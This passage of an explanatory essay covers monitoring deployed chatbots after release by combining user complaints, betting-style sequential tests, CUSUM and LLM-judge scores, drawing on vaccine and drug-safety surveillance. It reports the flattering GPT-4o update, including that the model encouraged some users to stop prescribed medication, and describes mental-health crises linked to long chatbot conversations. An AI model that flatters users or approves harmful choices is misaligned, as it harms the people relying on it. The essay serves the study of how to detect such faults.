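Fast releases also make faults more dangerous. Infants received about 1.5 million doses of the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield in its first nine months, while the rollout of the flattering GPT-4o took two days in a product with 500 million weekly users. Unless the company keeps some users on the old version, it has no unexposed group for comparison after the release.

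Complaints about a chatbot are also easier to organize, since a campaign needs only enough people willing to press a button. Medical charts can show whether an infant had a blocked bowel, but no similar record shows whether a chatbot has become "colder."

### Testing whether one group reports more than its share

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn from reports alone, by looking for groups of people who send more than their share of them. The analyst has to know what share of all users each group makes up. If a group makes up 10 percent of users but sends 17.5 percent of the reports, it is over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

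A group can be over-represented because it suffers more harm or because it reports harm more readily:

over-representation = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harm divided by the average number. If we assume that no group's relative reporting is above 1.25, an over-representation of at least 1.75 implies a relative risk of at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, so the group suffers harm at least 40 percent more often than average. We can't confirm this assumption from the reports. If the group reported harm 1.75 times as readily as average, an over-representation of 1.75 would be consistent with an average rate of harm.

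The test runs as reports arrive. In one version, a gambler bets that the next report will come from a certain group, and each report multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(x − βs)

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, s is the group's share of users, β is the over-representation to test for, and λ is the size of the bet. With s = 0.1, β = 1.75 and λ = 0.5, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.41, and any other report multiplies it by 0.91. A large profit means the group's over-representation is probably above 1.75.

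Each group has its own gambler. To keep the chance of ever wrongly flagging any of the 29 groups to at most 10 percent, each gambler must turn $1 into $290 before raising an alarm, instead of the $10 required for a single group. In practice, the higher threshold delayed the alarms only slightly.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and tested whether any group was over-represented by a factor of 2. With the reports in their original order, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on May 8, after 241 reports. Raising the factor to 3 delayed the first alarm only until April 5. Early studies of the problem did not separate the groups, and researchers later confirmed that young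 men were most at risk. But the test had the benefit of hindsight, because someone would first have had to decide to look at myocarditis, perhaps prompted by doctors' accounts of individual cases in early 2021.

A second experiment shows how misleading reports can affect the results. It used 2019 mortgage applications to three large American lenders and defined harm as denying a loan to someone with low debt relative to income. There were no real reports, so the researchers simulated them under three assumptions about who would complain. They compared 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The table gives the betting test's averages over 100 random orderings of the reports.

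| Who reports most readily | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of first group flagged | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of first group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All rejected applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with the weakest finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The alarm came soonest when most reports came from people who had not suffered the harm. The betting test still flagged groups that really were worse off. A faster test, whose guarantee holds only for large numbers of reports, was less reliable. When applicants with the weakest finances reported most, and β was 1.6, the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. In that simulation, one group's relative reporting was 2.7, so an over-representation of 1.6 could occur without any extra harm.

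For a chatbot, the groups could be languages, app versions or servers, though nobody seems to have tried this. Users don't know which server answered them, so they have little reason to report one server's faults more readily than another's. This makes the assumption about reporting safer for servers than for languages or countries. If faulty servers handled 16 percent of requests, as in the worst hour of Anthropic's routing fault, but accounted for 40 percent of complaints, they would be over-represented by a factor of 2.5, which would be hard to explain by reporting habits.

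The method can't detect a shift that affects everyone equally, because no group's share of the reports would change. To notice that GPT-4o had become more flattering, a company would have to track complaints about flattery per million conversations, or compare their share of all complaints with their share in earlier weeks.

### Who collects the reports, and what is running now

Many complaint systems treat each complaint as a separate problem. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must answer it. Researchers have found worrying patterns in the bureau's complaint database, but Dai, Raji and colleagues write in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026) that they know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from such patterns.

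Under a proposal that first appeared in 2025, people would report their experiences with one particular AI system, an organizer would combine the reports as they arrive, and certain results would lead to a planned action, such as withdrawing a new version. The organizer could be the AI company, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. The company has the best data and can fix the problem, but it can also ignore the findings. An outsider is more independent but sees little beyond the reports, can't change the model and may run out of money.

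Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. A hospital has tried part of the idea with an AI scribe. It grouped doctors' written feedback to find errors that could endanger patients, but it analyzed the feedback afterwards rather than as it arrived.

The closest thing to a running public monitor is PuLSE, which *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applies to posts in a Reddit community about ChatGPT. PuLSE's website updates daily. Software learns recurring topics from the posts, and a betting test raises an alert when a topic becomes more than 5 percent more common than it was in the past. When run on old posts, PuLSE raised an alert dated October 29, 2024, about people using ChatGPT as a therapist. Such posts had begun to increase after GPT-4o's release in May, so the alert came more than five months later, but still half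 a year before the public controversy over flattery.

That delay would be far too long for a sudden shift, but the increase in posts about therapy was gradual, and the community produced only about 107 posts on a typical day. The description of the topic mattered more than the number of topics monitored. With topics learned from the first 16 weeks of posts, the test never raised an alert about therapy. An increase in these posts also doesn't show whether ChatGPT changed or people found a new use for it.

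Other 2026 projects collect or pass on reports without testing for sudden changes. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and built a public demonstration that can send one report to many developers, security agencies and databases. It has only six required questions, but the team has not yet measured whether it leads to more reports. According to Mengesha and colleagues, developers of the most capable models had to report serious incidents in the European Union and California as of May 2026, and New York will follow in 2027. California's law covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, so a chatbot that suddenly starts flattering its users would be unlikely to qualify as a reportable incident.

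*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends requiring developers to report harms and letting users do so voluntarily. It suggests starting with a narrow list of harms, so that irrelevant reports don't hide the important ones, and revising the list as reports come in. A narrow list makes counts of reports easier to interpret, but it can exclude the unexpected faults that users are best placed to find.

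### Four ways to combine reports with scores

Drug researchers have already combined reports with other data. *Detecting Pharmacovigilance Signals Combining Electronic Medical Records With Spontaneous Reports* (Wang, Rastegar-Mojarad and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to screen for drug reactions using both reports and medical records. *Integrating electronic health records with other data sources for postmarket drug safety* (Kim, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reviews other combinations. Medical records show what happened to the patient, but a chatbot's automated scores usually describe only its answers.

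The table compares four methods for a chatbot. The comparison is an inference from the statistics, because no study seems to have tested the methods side by side.

| Method | Main assumption | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Add the evidence from reports and scores | We know how a shift affects the number of reports | Publicity alone causes an alarm |
| Raise an alarm on either source | Each source has a stable baseline | Weak evidence in both goes unnoticed |
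| Let a surge in reports lower the threshold for scores | The scores cover what people are complaining about | A new kind of fault leaves the scores unchanged |
| Turn complaints into a new question for the judge | People notice the fault and describe it | Silent harms never become questions |

**Adding the evidence** is fastest if its assumptions hold. CUSUM adds logarithms of likelihood ratios, and it can also add one for the day's complaints if chance errors in the two sources are independent. Suppose 200 complaints about flattery normally arrive each day, and the company expects a shift to double them. Under the Poisson model that vaccine monitors use, a day with c complaints adds c × ln 2 − 200 to the total. A day with 320 complaints adds 22. The threshold for one false alarm a year was 20.1, so a 60 percent increase in complaints would cause an alarm even if every score were normal.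 A popular news story could easily produce such an increase.

**Raising an alarm on either source** requires no assumption about how reports and scores are related. If each detector may cause half of the allowed false alarms, its threshold rises by ln 2, or about 0.7. That delays the detection of a rise in flattery from 5 to 15 percent by only about 10 answers. Dai, Gradu and colleagues divide the allowed false alarms among their groups in a similar way. But publicity can set off the report detector, and there is no alarm if both sources fall just short of their thresholds.

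**Lowering the threshold** limits the damage that misleading complaints can do. Suppose a surge in complaints lowers the threshold for the flattery scores from 20.1 to 17.1. An alarm still requires strong evidence from the scores, and if the model's behavior hasn't changed, even a permanent surge makes false alarms at most about 20 (e³) times as frequent. An engineer could tolerate up to 20 unnecessary reviews a year instead of one, but that many automatic rollbacks would be too many.

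The gain is small, however. Lowering the threshold by 3 saves about 43 answers when flattery rises to 15 percent, which is less than three seconds if the company scores 1,000 answers a minute. When flattery rises only to 6 percent, it saves about 3,000 answers, or five hours at 10 a minute. Scoring more answers when complaints surge would speed up detection more than lowering the threshold.

Of these methods, only **writing a new question** adds to the traits that the automated monitor measures. Complaints are a good source of new traits. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) analyzed 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI and found kinds of harm that were missing from experts' lists.

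### Why only later outputs count as evidence

When user reports raise a question about a model's behavior, the company must test it on different answers from the ones that prompted it. Suppose users might complain about 1,000 different oddities, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking unusually common in a given week even if the model hasn't changed. If the oddities vary independently, at least one will look unusually common in 63 percent of weeks. If the company tests that oddity on the same week's answers, it will seem to have found something that happens by chance only once in 1,000 weeks. The same oddity has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking unusually common the following week, so if it does, that is much stronger evidence of a real change.

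A problem suggested by user reports should be tested on other data, just as a gambler must place each bet before seeing the answer. Drug researchers make a similar distinction. *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* separates detecting a possible reaction in spontaneous reports from testing it in other data.

PuLSE also follows the rule, because analysts can start monitoring a topic at any time and for any reason, but the test compares only later posts with the earlier record. For a sudden shift, the earlier record should end before the complaints began, or the company will partly compare the new behavior with itself. The safest baseline is a random sample of old answers that nobody looked at while writing the question.

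Once the wording of the question is final, the company can send stored prompts to both the old and new versions and have the judge score the fresh answers, instead of waiting for new conversations. It can even use the prompts that led to complaints, because if the two versions behave alike, neither has an advantage on those prompts, however the company chose them. The comparison shows whether the versions differ, but not how common the fault is in ordinary use.

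### A worked example

Dai, Raji and colleagues mention that the flattering version of GPT-4o encouraged users to stop taking their medication. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers a minute, 500 of them about medicines. After a midnight update, it approves of users stopping a prescribed drug in 1 in 100 answers about medicines, up from 1 in 500. The company doesn't measure this, and it still happens in only 1 in 20,000 answers overall.

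If one affected user in 200 complains, complaints rise from about 7 a day to 36. The company could then proceed as follows:

1. At noon, a program that groups complaints by subject shows 18 about stopping medication, when three or four would be normal.
2. By 2 p.m., a reviewer has written a question that asks whether the answer approves of stopping a prescribed drug without talking to a doctor. The reviewer fixes the wording, the version of the judge and the alarm threshold.
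3. The judge scores 100,000 answers about medicines from before the update. It flags about 200, which gives a baseline of 0.2 percent. At the prices quoted earlier for short calls, this costs between about $20 and $160.
4. The judge scores every new answer about medicines, and a CUSUM set for a rise to 1 percent adds up the evidence.

The company may want to try 100 such questions a year and allow one false alarm in total. That requires a threshold of about 24, and by the first-order formula the alarm comes after about 3,000 answers, or 6 minutes. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 percent of acceptable answers, the measured rates would be about 1.2 and 2 percent, and detection would take about 22 minutes.

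Almost all of the 14-hour delay comes from waiting for complaints and writing the question, so sorting complaints faster could save hours, while a better detector would save only minutes. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how many people complain. If only one affected user in 5,000 complained, complaints would rise from about two a week to ten, and the cluster might take many days to stand out.

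### The case against relying on reports

People sometimes approve of answers that may harm them. OpenAI's thumbs-up data misled the company in this way before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Similarly, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that Claude conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower users, for example by distorting their view of reality, had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. The ratings covered whole conversations, and the study couldn't show how the same people would have rated a better answer. Still, a company should not treat rising approval as evidence that nothing is wrong.

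In the same data, ratings were well below normal when a user's value judgments or actions had actually become distorted. Perhaps some people recognize a harm only after they have acted on the advice. If so, asking them again a week later could reveal problems that an immediate rating misses. But ratings were still above normal when a user's view of reality had actually become distorted, so asking again might not help in those cases.

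A large number of complaints can also reflect something other than a fault. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the ChatGPT community on Reddit had almost 5,000 posts in about a week, compared with a usual 125 a day. Dai, Garcia and colleagues found that 27 percent of these posts expressed frustration with a version of the product, objected to the removal of GPT-4o or reported lost conversations. At least 30 percent of these complaints involved emotional attachment or support, although OpenAI's research had put only about 2 percent of messages in that category. The complaints were much better evidence of how much some people missed the old model than of how often GPT-5 gave bad answers.

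To tell whether publicity or a new fault caused a rise in complaints, a company can sort them by the date of the conversation instead of the date of the complaint. News coverage encourages people to report old conversations as well as recent ones, while a fault that began on Tuesday should produce few extra complaints about Monday's conversations. This check is an inference from how publicity and faults affect complaints, and it fails if people complain without attaching a conversation.

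Organized complaints are harder to recognize. Dai, Raji and colleagues warn of review bombing, in which a crowd floods a site with hostile ratings. Counting only one report per account stops a few active people from dominating the reports, but it doesn't stop a campaign with thousands of participants. A company can respond to such a campaign by giving the judge a new question, but require evidence from the answers before changing the model.

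Quiet harms, by contrast, can get too little attention. Flattery affected many kinds of users and produced funny or shocking screenshots, so examples spread quickly on X. In the same period, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises that seemed to have developed over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Dai, Raji and colleagues note that these accounts did not lead to such decisive action, partly because the problem was more complicated and perhaps also because Reddit posts draw attention to individual stories instead of patterns. Many people may not report problems at all, because they don't know where to complain or don't realize anything is wrong.

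Random sampling can correct some of these distortions. A company can invite randomly chosen users to answer a specific question about a recent conversation. If 10,000 of 500 million users organize a campaign, a random sample of 1,000 users will include an average of 0.02 campaigners. Even if every invited campaigner replied and only one in twenty of the other users did, campaigners would supply about 0.04 percent of the replies.

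A survey still misses harms that users don't recognize, so the judge should also score a random sample of conversations, regardless of user feedback. Rare harms are still hard to detect. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a survey with 1,000 replies has only about a 10 percent chance of including an affected user. Voluntary reports can find such a fault with less effort, as long as some affected users notice and report it.
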